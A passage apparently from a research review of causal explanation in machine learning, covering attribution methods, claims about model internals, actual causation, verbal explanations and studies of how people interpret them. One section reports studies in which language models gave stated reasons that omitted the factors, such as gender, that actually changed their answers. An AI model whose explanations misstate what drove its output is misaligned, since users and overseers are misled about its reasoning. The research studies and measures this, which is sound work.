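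In a test on a network that classified photographs of birds, FCI most consistently identified wing shape and wing pattern as causes of the network's classifications. LIME and SHAP highlighted the part of the image with the bird in it. Working with concepts has a real advantage here, because LIME and SHAP could not have separated wing shape from wing pattern, which are in the same pixels. But nobody knew the true causes, so Sani and colleagues could judge only whether the results looked sensible. The same is true of their other test, which used only 239 chest X-rays.

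The method also relies on observations and needs assumptions such as faithfulness, even though models are easy to experiment on. An experiment is better where one is possible. Sani and colleagues mention researchers who had photographs of the same skin lesions with and without violet markings. The researchers ran a commercial diagnostic tool on both versions and found that the markings changed how likely the tool was to classify a lesion as cancer.

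### Claims about inner components

Researchers can also experiment inside a network, where they can set any activation to any value. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that claims about inner components often go further than the experiments behind them. They sort the evidence by Pearl's three levels. Suppose we want to know how a language model labels film reviews as positive or negative.

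| Level | Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the activations of one layer, predicts the sentiment of a review | The layer contains information about sentiment | Whether the model uses that information |
| Intervention | Switching off a component (an ablation), or replacing its activations with those from another review, changes the labels on average | The component affects the labels of the reviews tested | Whether it is the only such component, and whether the result holds for other reviews |
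| Counterfactual | For one particular review, we know what the label would have been had the component been different | The component made the difference in this case | Whether it would in other cases |

A component can be enough to produce a result without being necessary for it. Suppose either of two components can make the model label a review as positive, and both are active. If we switch one off, the label stays the same, so we might wrongly conclude that this component doesn't matter. Switching it on in a negative review would change the label.

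With its randomness turned off, a model is a program with no hidden influences, so we can rerun it on the same input with one activation changed and see exactly what would have happened. Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled data, which seems too pessimistic for raw activations. Their own worked example allows such a claim about a single run.

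We can be wrong to describe that number as "sentiment". Suppose every comedy in our data got good reviews and every horror film got bad ones. A direction in the activations that separates good reviews from bad ones would also separate comedy from horror. If we changed the activations along this direction and the label flipped, the reason could be the genre. Joshi and colleagues point out that, as with features that always vary together, we can't separate such concepts without different data, such as reviews of bad comedies.

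In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models, about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, for instance when a paper used a probe to show that a layer "encodes" a concept. The figure depends heavily on how one reads such verbs, since some researchers may use "encodes" to mean only that a probe works.

Some researchers, who call their approach pragmatic, doubt that so much theory is needed. Nanda and others set out this view in 2025. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should pick test tasks that matter for their final goal and judge methods by how well they perform on those tasks. Some evidence supports this view. Probes predict sentiment accurately, and chess grandmasters have improved by studying concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program.

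Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test is weak evidence about other situations unless the test rules out alternative explanations. They cite probes that failed on new kinds of data, and edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working on paraphrased questions. A pragmatist could answer that the remedy is to test on new data and paraphrases too. That seems right for someone who only wants to filter out negative reviews, since failures will show up and can be fixed. It is less convincing when the first failure would do serious harm, or when someone has asked *why* the model gave an answer, because a filter that works by detecting horror films would still give a wrong explanation of how the model judges sentiment.

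### Do a model's stated reasons match what moved its answer?

The easiest way to investigate why a language model gave an answer is to ask it. However, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the model produces its explanation in a separate computation after the answer, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever caused the answer. The model might construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

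We can test a model's stated reason by changing the input. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short description. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

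Matton and colleagues turn this into a general measure. For each concept in a question, they estimate how much the model's answers shift when they change the concept, and how often the model's explanations mention it. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the two. They use a second language model to make the changes, so the measure has the same weakness as the rewritten CVs.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones do better than this example suggests. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Other language models predicted how each model would answer a similar question, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. For example, an increase in accuracy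 from 70% to 76% would close 20% of the gap.

This is good evidence that the explanations carry information, but not that they identify the causes. When Mayne and colleagues replaced GPT-5 models' explanations with ones that other companies' models had written for the same answers, the figure fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. So most of the benefit came from reasons that any capable model might give for the same answer. Across the five model families, a model's own explanation added 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

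Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that tests of faithfulness don't suit language models, partly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness. For one model, Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have closed 78% of the gap, while the real predictors closed 36%. Randomness therefore accounted for about a third of the gap that the real predictors left open.

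It isn't clear that larger models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input to change their own answer, and found that each doubling in size was associated with a success rate 12 percentage points higher. Mayne and colleagues also found that small open models improved with size, but saw no clear trend among commercial models.

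When a model says it rejected an option because a fact was missing, we can test that reason by supplying the fact. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked models which of several films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B ruled out one film, saying that its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length had no such effect.

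The results were mixed over many questions. With three small models and four options, the missing fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or with six options. The clearest result came from the six-option version, where an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the option the model had named than to one the model hadn't mentioned. Some switches may therefore have happened because the edit drew attention to the named option.

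Training can improve the reasons a model states for its answers. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word into a question and checked whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the word. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If inserting "secretly" before "stays late" changes the answer to "to take credit", the explanation should mention the secrecy.

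In two models with 8 billion parameters, the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it was initially close to zero. Cheah and colleagues then trained the models to predict which words would change their answers. The models became fairly good at this, with a correlation of over 0.66, but still struggled to mention those words in their explanations. Only a second kind of training, which rewarded them for mentioning a word exactly when it had changed the answer, raised the correlation for explanations to as much as 0.66.

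The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but much less to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, one of the two models got slightly better at reporting that a user's stated opinion had swayed its answer, and the other did not. Developers who train models this way may get accurate explanations of the influences they thought to include but learn little about others.

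## How is a causal model turned into an explanation a person can use?

Someone who has a complete and correct causal model must still decide which causes are worth mentioning, work out which of them made a difference in this case, and find words that the listener will understand before she can explain an event to another person. Researchers have proposed methods for each step but have tested few of these methods on people.

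### Which causes are worth mentioning?

Lewis's car crash had a bald tyre, an icy road and a drunk driver among its causes, and each of these had causes of its own. The same problem comes up in a much smaller model:

fire := lightning and dry ground and oxygen

Suppose all three were present and a forest burned. If any one had been missing, there would have been no fire, so they have the same role in the equation. Yet hardly anyone would explain a forest fire by citing the oxygen in the air.

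A foil, the case a person compares the event with, can determine which cause to give. If someone asks why the forest burned today rather than yesterday, the answer is lightning, because the ground was dry on both days. If they ask why this forest burned and the one in the next valley did not, although lightning struck both, the answer is dry ground. A program can find these answers by comparing the two cases and keeping only the causes that differ.

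People often ask "why?" without giving a foil, the alternative they want the event compared with. Tim Miller's 2019 review of research on how people explain things is a common starting point. According to Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, Miller characterised explanations as "contrastive, selective, and social", meaning that people explain an event by comparing it with an alternative, mention only a few of its causes, and adapt what they say to the listener.

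A common way to select a cause is by how unusual it is. Suppose lightning strikes on one day in a hundred, the ground is dry on half of all days, and oxygen is always present. If we replace today's lightning with the value from a randomly chosen day, the fire disappears 99% of the time. For dry ground the figure is 50%, and for oxygen it is zero. Counterfactual Shapley values use a similar comparison. Such comparisons require knowing how common each value is, which the causal graph doesn't show. In a laboratory that keeps oxygen out, oxygen is unusual, so a leak of it would be the obvious explanation for a fire.

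People judge events by what should happen as well as by what usually happens. A watchman who sleeps through every shift does nothing unusual when he sleeps through a fire, but the owner will still blame him because he was supposed to be awake. To reproduce this judgment, the analyst has to compare what the watchman did with what he should have done.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a definition of explanation that depends on which situations the listener considers possible. The explanation must contain enough facts to guarantee the outcome in all of those situations, and no more than necessary. At least one of the facts must also be part of an actual cause, which the next part of this section defines. If the outcome is a forest fire, a visitor who hasn't heard about the drought needs to hear about both the lightning and the dry ground, since lightning alone would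 not have burned a wet forest, while a ranger who knows about the drought needs to hear only about the lightning. Neither needs to hear about oxygen, because neither considers it possible that there was none.

This is an elegant way to explain a fire by citing the lightning and leaving out the oxygen, but the system needs a model of the listener as well as a model of the world. A bank that explains thousands of refusals would have to guess what each applicant knows.

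A third basis for selecting a cause is whether the listener can act on it. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues, in *One counterfactual does not make an explanation*, tested this with a questionnaire about heartburn, car accidents and loans. Each question offered two true explanations. For example, a person would not have had heartburn if they had had less stomach acid, which is a direct cause, or if they had eaten a banana, which works through a longer causal chain but is easier to do. Participants also rated how easy each variable was to change.

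In the 49 valid questionnaires, participants chose the more actionable explanation in 402 of 637 answers (63%). The preference was strongest for heartburn (70%) and weakest for loans (57%), where it was not statistically significant. But the people in all three scenarios wanted to know what they could change, so the questions favoured actionable answers. Someone who suspects discrimination and asks why a bank refused her a loan may prefer a different explanation. The study measured which explanations participants found useful, but not whether they understood them.

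Naming only causes that people can change would also hide discrimination, for example when developers leave race out of counterfactual explanations. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* therefore recommends finding the causes first and then considering what the applicant can do about them.

### Which causes made a difference this time?

The simplest test for a cause is the "but for" test, under which a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose it rained last night while the sprinkler was running, and either alone would have made the lawn wet. The lawn would still have been wet without the rain, and also without the sprinkler, so neither is a cause under this test.

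The test also gives the wrong answer when one cause prevents another from acting. Suppose the sprinkler has a sensor and runs only on dry nights. It rained, so the sprinkler stayed off. Without the rain, the sprinkler would have run and the lawn would still have been wet, so the test again doesn't count the rain as a cause, even though no other water reached the lawn.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" to deal with such cases. In the modified version that Chockler and Halpern use, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

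1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold these variables at their actual values, changing the facts would prevent the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the set of facts meets the second condition.

The second condition solves the problem with the sensor. The sprinkler was in fact off. If we keep it off and remove the rain, the lawn stays dry, so the rain was an actual cause.

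If it rained while the sprinkler was on, removing the rain and holding the sprinkler at its actual value still leaves the lawn wet. But if we remove the rain and turn the sprinkler off, the lawn stays dry, so the two together are an actual cause and the rain is part of it. Chockler and Halpern reach the same conclusion about two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest when one match would have been enough.

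This doesn't settle how much responsibility each part deserves. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern proposed a score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on the part being scored. The rain would get 1/2, because we would first have to turn off the sprinkler. With two sprinklers running, it would get 1/3. This score is one of the few ideas in the area that researchers have compared with human judgment. In a 2010 experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, it predicted better than competing models how people divided responsibility within a group.

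The definition can take a lot of computation to apply because the second condition may require searching through every set of variables that we could hold fixed. With 20 other variables there are more than a million such sets, and we may have to try many alternative values for each. Every pixel is a variable in an image classifier, so an exact search is feasible only for very small images, according to Chockler and Halpern. They add that existing approximations come very close to the exact answer for all but very convoluted inputs.

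### Probabilistic Causal Impact

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (September 2026) introduces a method called Probabilistic Causal Impact, or PCI, that replaces the search with random sampling. To score a feature, it repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw the unobserved background influences at random.
2. Draw a set of suspected causes that includes the feature, and a set of other variables to hold at their actual values.
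3. Run the causal model with the suspected causes at their actual values, then run it again with different values.
4. Count a success if the outcome stays the same in the first run and changes in the second.

The score is the share of successes, scaled by how often a random draw would include the feature. In the lawn example with the sensor, we can either hold the sprinkler off or let it respond. Without rain, the lawn is dry in the first case and wet in the second. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts the rain as a cause because it requires only one choice under which removing the rain changes the outcome. PCI gives the rain a score of 1/2 if both choices are equally likely.

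Averaging also lets an analyst give less weight to unlikely circumstances. Suppose a man drops a match far from a petrol station, and it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the pumps. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, dropping the match is a cause of the fire at the station, just as it would be if he had stood beside a pump. With PCI, an analyst can give the case involving the squirrel less weight.

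The main example is a fictional Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks men's credit and rejects women without a check. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she were a man, it would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway. If her credit were good, it would still have rejected her without checking, so neither factor passes the but-for test. But Alice did not in fact fail a credit check, and if we hold that fixed, changing her gender gets her the loan. So her gender, not her credit, was an actual cause of the rejection.

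In a more realistic version, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and sometimes overrides the result. Bob, a man with bad credit, also gets rejected. The table compares PCI with a variant of PCI that never holds other variables fixed.

| Person and feature | Nothing held fixed | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, gender | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Alice, credit | 0.240 | 0.199 |
| Bob, gender | 0.038 | 0.019 |
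| Bob, credit | 0.228 | 0.119 |

PCI scores Alice's gender higher than her credit, as it should, but the gap is small. This is partly because the calculation doesn't assume that Alice was among the women whose credit the bank never checked. A bigger reason is that PCI often changes several features at once. About nine tenths of the score for Alice's credit comes from runs that also changed her gender. If each run changed only one feature, gender would score about four times as high as credit. The analyst chooses how many features to change together, and an applicant who saw only the scores wouldn't know about this choice.

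A nonzero PCI score also doesn't prove that something was a cause. In another example, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water with a dose that has only a one in ten chance of being fatal, and another shoots a hole in the canteen. The traveller dies of thirst. The shooter scores 1/2 and the poisoner 1/8. When the dose is harmless, the poisoner's score comes entirely from runs in which the method also changed what the shooter did. Turning these scores into a verbal explanation would require a rule for when to leave the poisoner out.

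PCI makes larger models manageable. In tests with a 60-minute limit, the exact search ran out of time at 17 variables, while PCI reached its limit somewhere between 73 and 145. It identified causes correctly 85% of the time in models with up to 89 variables. In the worst case, where only one set of fixed variables out of millions would show that a factor was a cause, random sampling is still as slow as trying every set. PCI also needs a full causal model with all its equations, and errors in the model produce wrong scores without warning. Its tests compare the scores with formal definitions and simulations but don't measure what people understand from the scores.

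### "Because", "although" and "mostly"

*Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) proposes Structural Causal Explanations, a method that produces sentences instead of scores. Its example is Hans, a 93-year-old man who moves with difficulty.

The causal graph has four variables. Age affects food habits and health, food habits affect health, and health affects mobility. Someone asks why Hans's mobility is bad. The question is valid only if his mobility really is below average, and it is, at 26.2 compared with 35.6. The algorithm then looks at each direct cause and checks whether Hans's value pushes the result in the direction that needs explaining:

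- If it does, the word is "because".
- If it pushes the other way, the word is "although".
- If there are several direct causes, the one with the strongest effect also gets "mostly".

It repeats this for the causes of those causes until it reaches variables that have no causes in the graph.

| Arrow | Usual effect | Hans | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health → mobility | Better health increases mobility | Both are below average | Because |
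| Age → health | Higher age worsens health | Age is high, health is bad | Mostly because |
| Food habits → health | Better food improves health | Food is good, health is bad | Although |

The combined explanation is that Hans moves badly because he is in poor health, and that his health is poor mostly because he is old, although he eats well. This contains more causal information than a list of importance scores because it separates the direct cause from the indirect ones and shows that age and food have opposite effects.

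The rule for "mostly" is the weakest part, because it compares the strengths of the effects but ignores how far each value is from average. In the earlier loan example, the bank's score was income plus twice savings, both in thousands of dollars. Suppose an applicant earns $30,000 less than average and has saved $1,000 less. His income directly lowers his score by 30 points and his savings lower it by 2, but the explanation would be that his score is low mostly because of his savings. If the bank recorded savings in dollars, the coefficient would shrink from 2 to 0.002, and the explanation would be that his score is low mostly because of his income.

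The rules also fail when the real cause is missing from the model. If a healthy young woman has broken her leg and nobody recorded it, the algorithm can report only that her mobility is bad although her health is good. Zečević and colleagues suggest that a modified version could output "unknown reasons", so the reader would at least know that something is missing.

Zečević and colleagues prove that the output of any causal discovery method can be turned into sentences like these, so their approach is widely applicable, but the sentences are only as good as the graph. When they applied a discovery method that assumes straight-line effects to data about Hans in which the effects were curved, it added an arrow from age to mobility and got the effect of food backwards. The resulting explanation said that Hans's health is bad mostly because of his good food habits. They see this as an advantage,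 since an absurd sentence immediately reveals a bad graph. This works for food and health, where everyone knows roughly what to expect, but it would work less well for subjects the reader knows nothing about, which are the ones on which people most need explanations.

Zečević and colleagues asked 22 people which everyday variables cause which, and built graphs from their answers. Explanations based on these graphs were closer to the expected ones than explanations based on learned graphs, but the survey did not test whether the explanations help. Some participants described loops, such as treatment leading to recovery and recovery then reducing the need for treatment. The original algorithm can't express these because its graphs have no loops and don't represent time.

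*Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) extends the method to events that unfold over time, so that Hans's health this year depends partly on his health last year. The algorithm arranges the reasons in a tree, writes a separate sentence for each variable, and combines years in which the reasons were the same. It can also describe the later effects of an action, and compare a person with a benchmark other than the average, such as the lowest tenth of the population.

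Adding time makes selection even harder. The answer to the question about Hans is now that his mobility has been below average for three years because it was poor the year before and because his health is weak this year. This may be true, but a variable's own past is often its least informative cause as well as its strongest, and someone who asks why Hans can't walk well learns little from hearing that he couldn't walk well last year either.

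Dhami and Kersting also explain the behaviour of a software agent in a simple video game, using graphs learned from 500 recorded games. One agent usually picks up a power-up, runs into the enemy and then heads for the goal. According to the forward-looking explanation, targeting the enemy has a positive effect on the enemy's existence and a negative effect on killing it in the next time step. The first effect is probably a correlation learned as a cause, since the agent can target an enemy only if there is one.

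The latest version, *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)* (Zečević, Dhami and Kersting, 2026), combines the static and temporal methods in one theory. It presents them as an alternative to explanations from large language models, which it describes as fluent but often unfaithful to how the data arose. It includes a user study of how well the explanations match people's own causal judgments in everyday domains. Agreement with people's existing beliefs is evidence that the format is natural, but it doesn't show that readers learn anything new from an explanation.

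All these methods use a handful of fixed phrases, while ordinary language has many ways to describe causes. Baglini and Bar-Asher Siegal (2025), in *Modelling linguistic causation*, use structural equations to analyse how verbs that describe a change, as in "the wind opened the door", differ in meaning from the verb "cause", as in "the wind caused the door to open". If such differences matter to readers, swapping one phrase for another could change what an explanation claims, even when the causal model stays the same.

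Deng and colleagues tested two ways of describing causal graphs in words. They gave 240 Chinese-speaking adults two causal graphs, one about private tutoring and one about interest rates. Half also received a direct description of the causal relationships, and the other half received a story with the same facts and numbers. Those who read the direct description answered 87.9% of the questions correctly, and those who read the story answered 91.5%. The difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

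The story seemed to help most with questions about mediators. For example, tutoring affects test scores partly by changing how much students sleep, so a comparison of students who sleep equally long would miss part of its effect. In a secondary analysis, the story raised accuracy on these questions by about nine percentage points. But the test was easy, with 77% of participants getting everything right, and everyone had to understand what "controlling for a variable" means to take part. No group saw the graphs alone, so the experiment can't show whether either text was better than none.

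### What the wording hides

The word "because" doesn't show readers whether a causal link comes from a randomised trial, an expert's opinion or an algorithm's uncertain output. Using data on altitude and temperature, Zečević and colleagues found that the same discovery method could learn that altitude affects temperature or that temperature affects altitude, depending on its random starting point. The resulting explanation could therefore be that it is cold on the Matterhorn because the mountain is high, or that the mountain is high because it is cold. Both are worded with equal certainty, and a reader who sees only one can't tell that the method could also have produced the other. A developer could run the method several times and print "because" only where the direction stays the same, though the method could still make the same mistake every time.

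An explanation could instead mention where each arrow came from. For the Alzheimer's graph in an earlier section, it might say that two of the five experts had drawn a particular arrow. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, every text included a statement about the limits of the model, so the experiment can't show whether readers paid attention to it.

An explanation can also easily lose the uncertainty about an effect's size. "Mostly" describes which effect is larger, but a reader could take it to mean "probably". "Probably" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to either of two probabilities that Chockler and Halpern give for an uncertain explanation: how likely it is that the stated facts would have been enough for the outcome, and how likely it is that they were part of an actual cause, given that they and the outcome both occurred. For example, if campers were also nearby, "lightning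 probably explains the fire" might refer to a 90% chance that lightning would have been enough to start a fire or a 60% chance that it started this one.

Like FADO, PCI normally averages over the causal models that fit the data. This can hide differences between the models and produce a score that is wrong for every one of them. PCI's developers note that an analyst could report the range of scores instead.

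Stating the condition that the answer depends on may sometimes be clearer. The loan applicant from earlier sections could be told that a $10,000 raise will be enough if he saves half of it, and that a $20,000 raise will be enough even if he saves none. He can judge for himself whether he can meet the condition, without knowing anything about causal graphs. The studies in this section did not test this kind of wording.

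Even the word "if" can be ambiguous. Butz and colleagues describe an experiment by Rips and Edwards about simple machines in which component A always makes component B operate. When asked whether A had operated if B didn't, people tended to answer no. When asked whether A would operate if someone *prevented* B from operating, they tended to answer yes. In the first question, B's failure to operate is evidence about A, whereas the second describes an intervention on B. "If your savings had been higher" has the same two meanings. An applicant could imagine someone adding money to his account, or having earned more and so saved more. A bank can avoid the ambiguity by describing the action, for example "if you had paid another $10,000 into your account".

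Finally, the listener may not know what a variable's name means. In a second study, Deng and colleagues watched 24 people with little or no training in causal inference use graphs, direct texts and stories to answer questions about rice farming, education and supply chains. One participant didn't know the terms "leaf-area index" and "lodging rate" (lodging is when a crop falls over), but understood the connection after reading in the story that plants with too much leaf area are more likely to fall. The same participant complained that the story contained unnecessary details.

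Of the 24 participants, 22 found some of the text too long, repetitive or technical, but 20 used the direct text to check details that the graph didn't show, such as whether an arrow meant an increase or a decrease. When asked to describe an ideal explanation, 21 wanted one that adapts to their needs, for example by giving a short answer first, with more detail available when they got stuck.

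## What do people conclude from the explanations they are given?

A bank may correctly tell an applicant that its model would have approved him with $10,000 more in savings. He could still wrongly conclude, for example, that saving more would make him better able to repay. Researchers have tested how often people make this kind of mistake, what corrects it, and whether people make better decisions when given true causal information.

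### Should Tom buy an office plant?

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend called Tom who wants a higher salary. The participants judged nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise people's pay. Others, such as an office plant, seem irrelevant, and a few, such as a penthouse apartment, are more likely to be effects of a high salary than causes. Tešić and Hahn assigned people at random to three groups:

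- The first group heard nothing about AI.
- The second learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- The third also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Everyone then answered two main questions about each factor, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the office plant, the question about association was whether they would expect people who have one to earn more. The question about intervention was whether they would recommend that Tom buy one in the hope of raising his salary.

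People who read the explanations were more willing to recommend action than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both). But their expectations about who earns more did not differ clearly from those of people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.36). So the explanations seem to have changed what people thought Tom could achieve by acting, but not how well they thought each factor predicts salary. The effect did not appear for degrees or for working in the public or private sector, probably because most people already believed that these affect pay. The effect was also fairly small, since differences between the groups accounted for only about 3% of the variation in answers.

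This is good evidence that people treat explanations of a model as advice about the world, but weaker evidence that counterfactual explanations are especially misleading. The third group learned that each factor could flip the prediction by itself, while the second group had no idea how much any factor mattered to the system. No group saw a list of importance scores, which would also have given some information about how much each factor mattered.

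### A warning about correlation

In a second experiment with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn gave half of each group a warning. For people who read explanations, the warning said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with higher salary does not necessarily cause it, and that the explanations describe these correlations too. The warning appeared on its own page, and participants saw a reminder before they answered.

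The warning made people who read explanations less willing to recommend action (p = 0.01), leaving them about as willing as people who had seen only the prediction. They were still more willing than people who had heard nothing about AI. The warning therefore removed the extra effect of the explanations, but not the effect of hearing that an AI system used these factors.

A general warning like this also can't identify which correlations are causal. It seems to have made people less willing to act on almost all the factors, when ideally it would have done so for office plants but not for degrees. Someone would need to know what causes differences in salaries to say which factors Tom should act on. It is unclear whether the warning would work on a bank's website, where people might not read it, or how long its effect would last.

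### Employment counsellors and SHAP

Tom was imaginary, so nobody lost anything if he got bad advice. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) studied real decisions at a public employment service in the European Union. When someone registered as unemployed, a counsellor judged whether their risk of staying unemployed for a year or more was low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors first saw a model's assessment, which they could keep or override. At three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six features that most influenced the assessment, according to SHAP. At three other centres, 77 counsellors saw only the assessment. The researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed.

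The model tended to associate a college degree with higher risk, while counsellors who saw no SHAP features tended to lower their risk estimates for graduates. The model's pattern could be a collider effect. If graduates usually find work easily, those who still register as unemployed may have other difficulties that the data don't record. Wan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They analysed 5,728 cases in which the model had predicted high risk. When college education was not among the six features, counsellors who saw SHAP were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who did not. When it was among them, the gap grew by another 10 points, to about 14. Most of the harm came from cases in which counsellors overrode the model:

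| College education among the six features | Effect of seeing SHAP on accuracy | Effect on confidence (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor kept the model's assessment | −7 points | +0.17 |
| Counsellor overrode it | −19 points | −0.06 |

Wan and colleagues call their interpretation "causal overattribution". They suggest that the display drew counsellors' attention to a feature they already had a strong belief about, and away from other relevant features, and that the counsellors then gave that feature too much causal weight. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure what the counsellors attended to or what they thought causes unemployment. A counsellor might instead have seen "college education" listed as a reason for high risk, concluded that the model was broken, and ignored it. Both explanations predict more bad overrides for graduates.

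The comparison also involves only six job centres, which could have differed in other ways. The additional 10 points are more convincing than the first 3.5, because a centre with generally weaker counsellors would have done worse on both kinds of case. But the result could still be misleading if the two sets of centres treated graduates differently for some other reason. The pandemic began during the experiment, so the counsellors' optimism about graduates might have been more accurate in a normal year.

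An explanation can also make people more confident when it agrees with them. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) identified seven features that seemed to drive the counsellors' final judgments, such as age and whether the person received a social integration subsidy. Seeing the SHAP list raised counsellors' confidence by 0.28 points more when it included at least four of these features than when it included none. That extra confidence has little justification, since a model's use of age doesn't show that the counsellor is right about why older people stay unemployed.

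These effects may extend beyond the decision being explained. Bauer et al. (2023) found that feature-based explanations changed how people understood the world, and that people revised their beliefs selectively, which let misconceptions persist and even build up. The changes also affected their behaviour in related areas. A counsellor who learned something false from a SHAP list might therefore keep applying it after the employment service stopped using the model.

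### Reading a score as advice

The counsellors may have read the SHAP list correctly, as a list of the model's reasons, and still have used it badly. Other people misread the scores themselves. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an applicant, Alex, who wanted a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three explanations of the model's output:

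- SHAP scores for six features.
- A counterfactual explanation, with the smallest changes that would give Alex a better result.
- An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve for each feature, which plots how Alex's result would change if that feature varied and the others stayed fixed.

Four of the nine used the sign of a SHAP score to decide whether Alex should increase or decrease the feature. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and Alex should increase them. This can lead to the opposite of the right advice. An applicant with more debt than average can get a negative score for debt and, following this reasoning, he would borrow more.

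People misread the other explanations too. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation were the most important ones, and all nine tried to judge importance from the ICE curves, for example by picking the steepest. Xuan and colleagues found that people usually understood the information an explanation contained. When they wanted to know something else, they rarely noticed that the answer was missing, and they made assumptions to fill the gap.

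More information did not reliably help the interviewees. The three explanations together answered every question, but many interviewees who saw them side by side stuck with their favourite and used the others to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that answered questions by fetching a suitable explanation did not reliably correct them either, because it never explained why their first reading had been wrong.

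Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, to fix this. Suppose someone looking at an ICE curve asks which feature mattered most. The chatbot works in four steps:

1. It identifies what the person wants to know, here the importance of each feature.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer this.
3. If not, it says so and gives the reason, here that the curve shows the effect of changing one feature and doesn't measure how much that feature contributed to the current result.
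4. It shows an explanation that does answer the question, here the SHAP scores.

The researchers tested it online with 316 people, about half of whom saw SHAP scores and half ICE curves. Some people had no chatbot, some had a version that stopped after the third step, and some had the full version. Those with a chatbot practised on two applicants, and then everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without help. The explanation didn't contain the answers to six of the ten questions, so the right response to those six was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave this response when it was right.

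| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot that only explains the limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The full chatbot seems to have taught people what the explanation covers, rather than just to choose "cannot tell" whenever they were unsure. If they had only learned to do that, they should have done worse on the four questions that the explanation did answer, but they did better. With SHAP scores, for instance, accuracy on these questions was 67.6% without a chatbot and 80.4% with the full version. People who had used the full chatbot still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions a few minutes later.

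People's own impressions would not have revealed most of this. They rated the explanations about equally easy to understand whether or not they had used a chatbot, although their own accuracy differed greatly between the two cases.

However, all the questions were about the model. The test did not measure whether people thought a higher model score meant a better borrower, or expected one change in Alex's life to cause others. The extra explanations don't show how one change could cause others either, because an ICE curve keeps every other feature fixed. Someone could answer all ten questions correctly and still make the mistake that Tešić and Hahn studied.

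### Predicting a model without understanding it

More accurate explanations should help people understand a model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate they need to be, using 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted line graphs into two classes. An explanation highlighted the part of each graph that had supposedly determined the class. The researchers had designed the AI's rule, so they could make the highlighted part overlap with the part that actually determined the class by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more.

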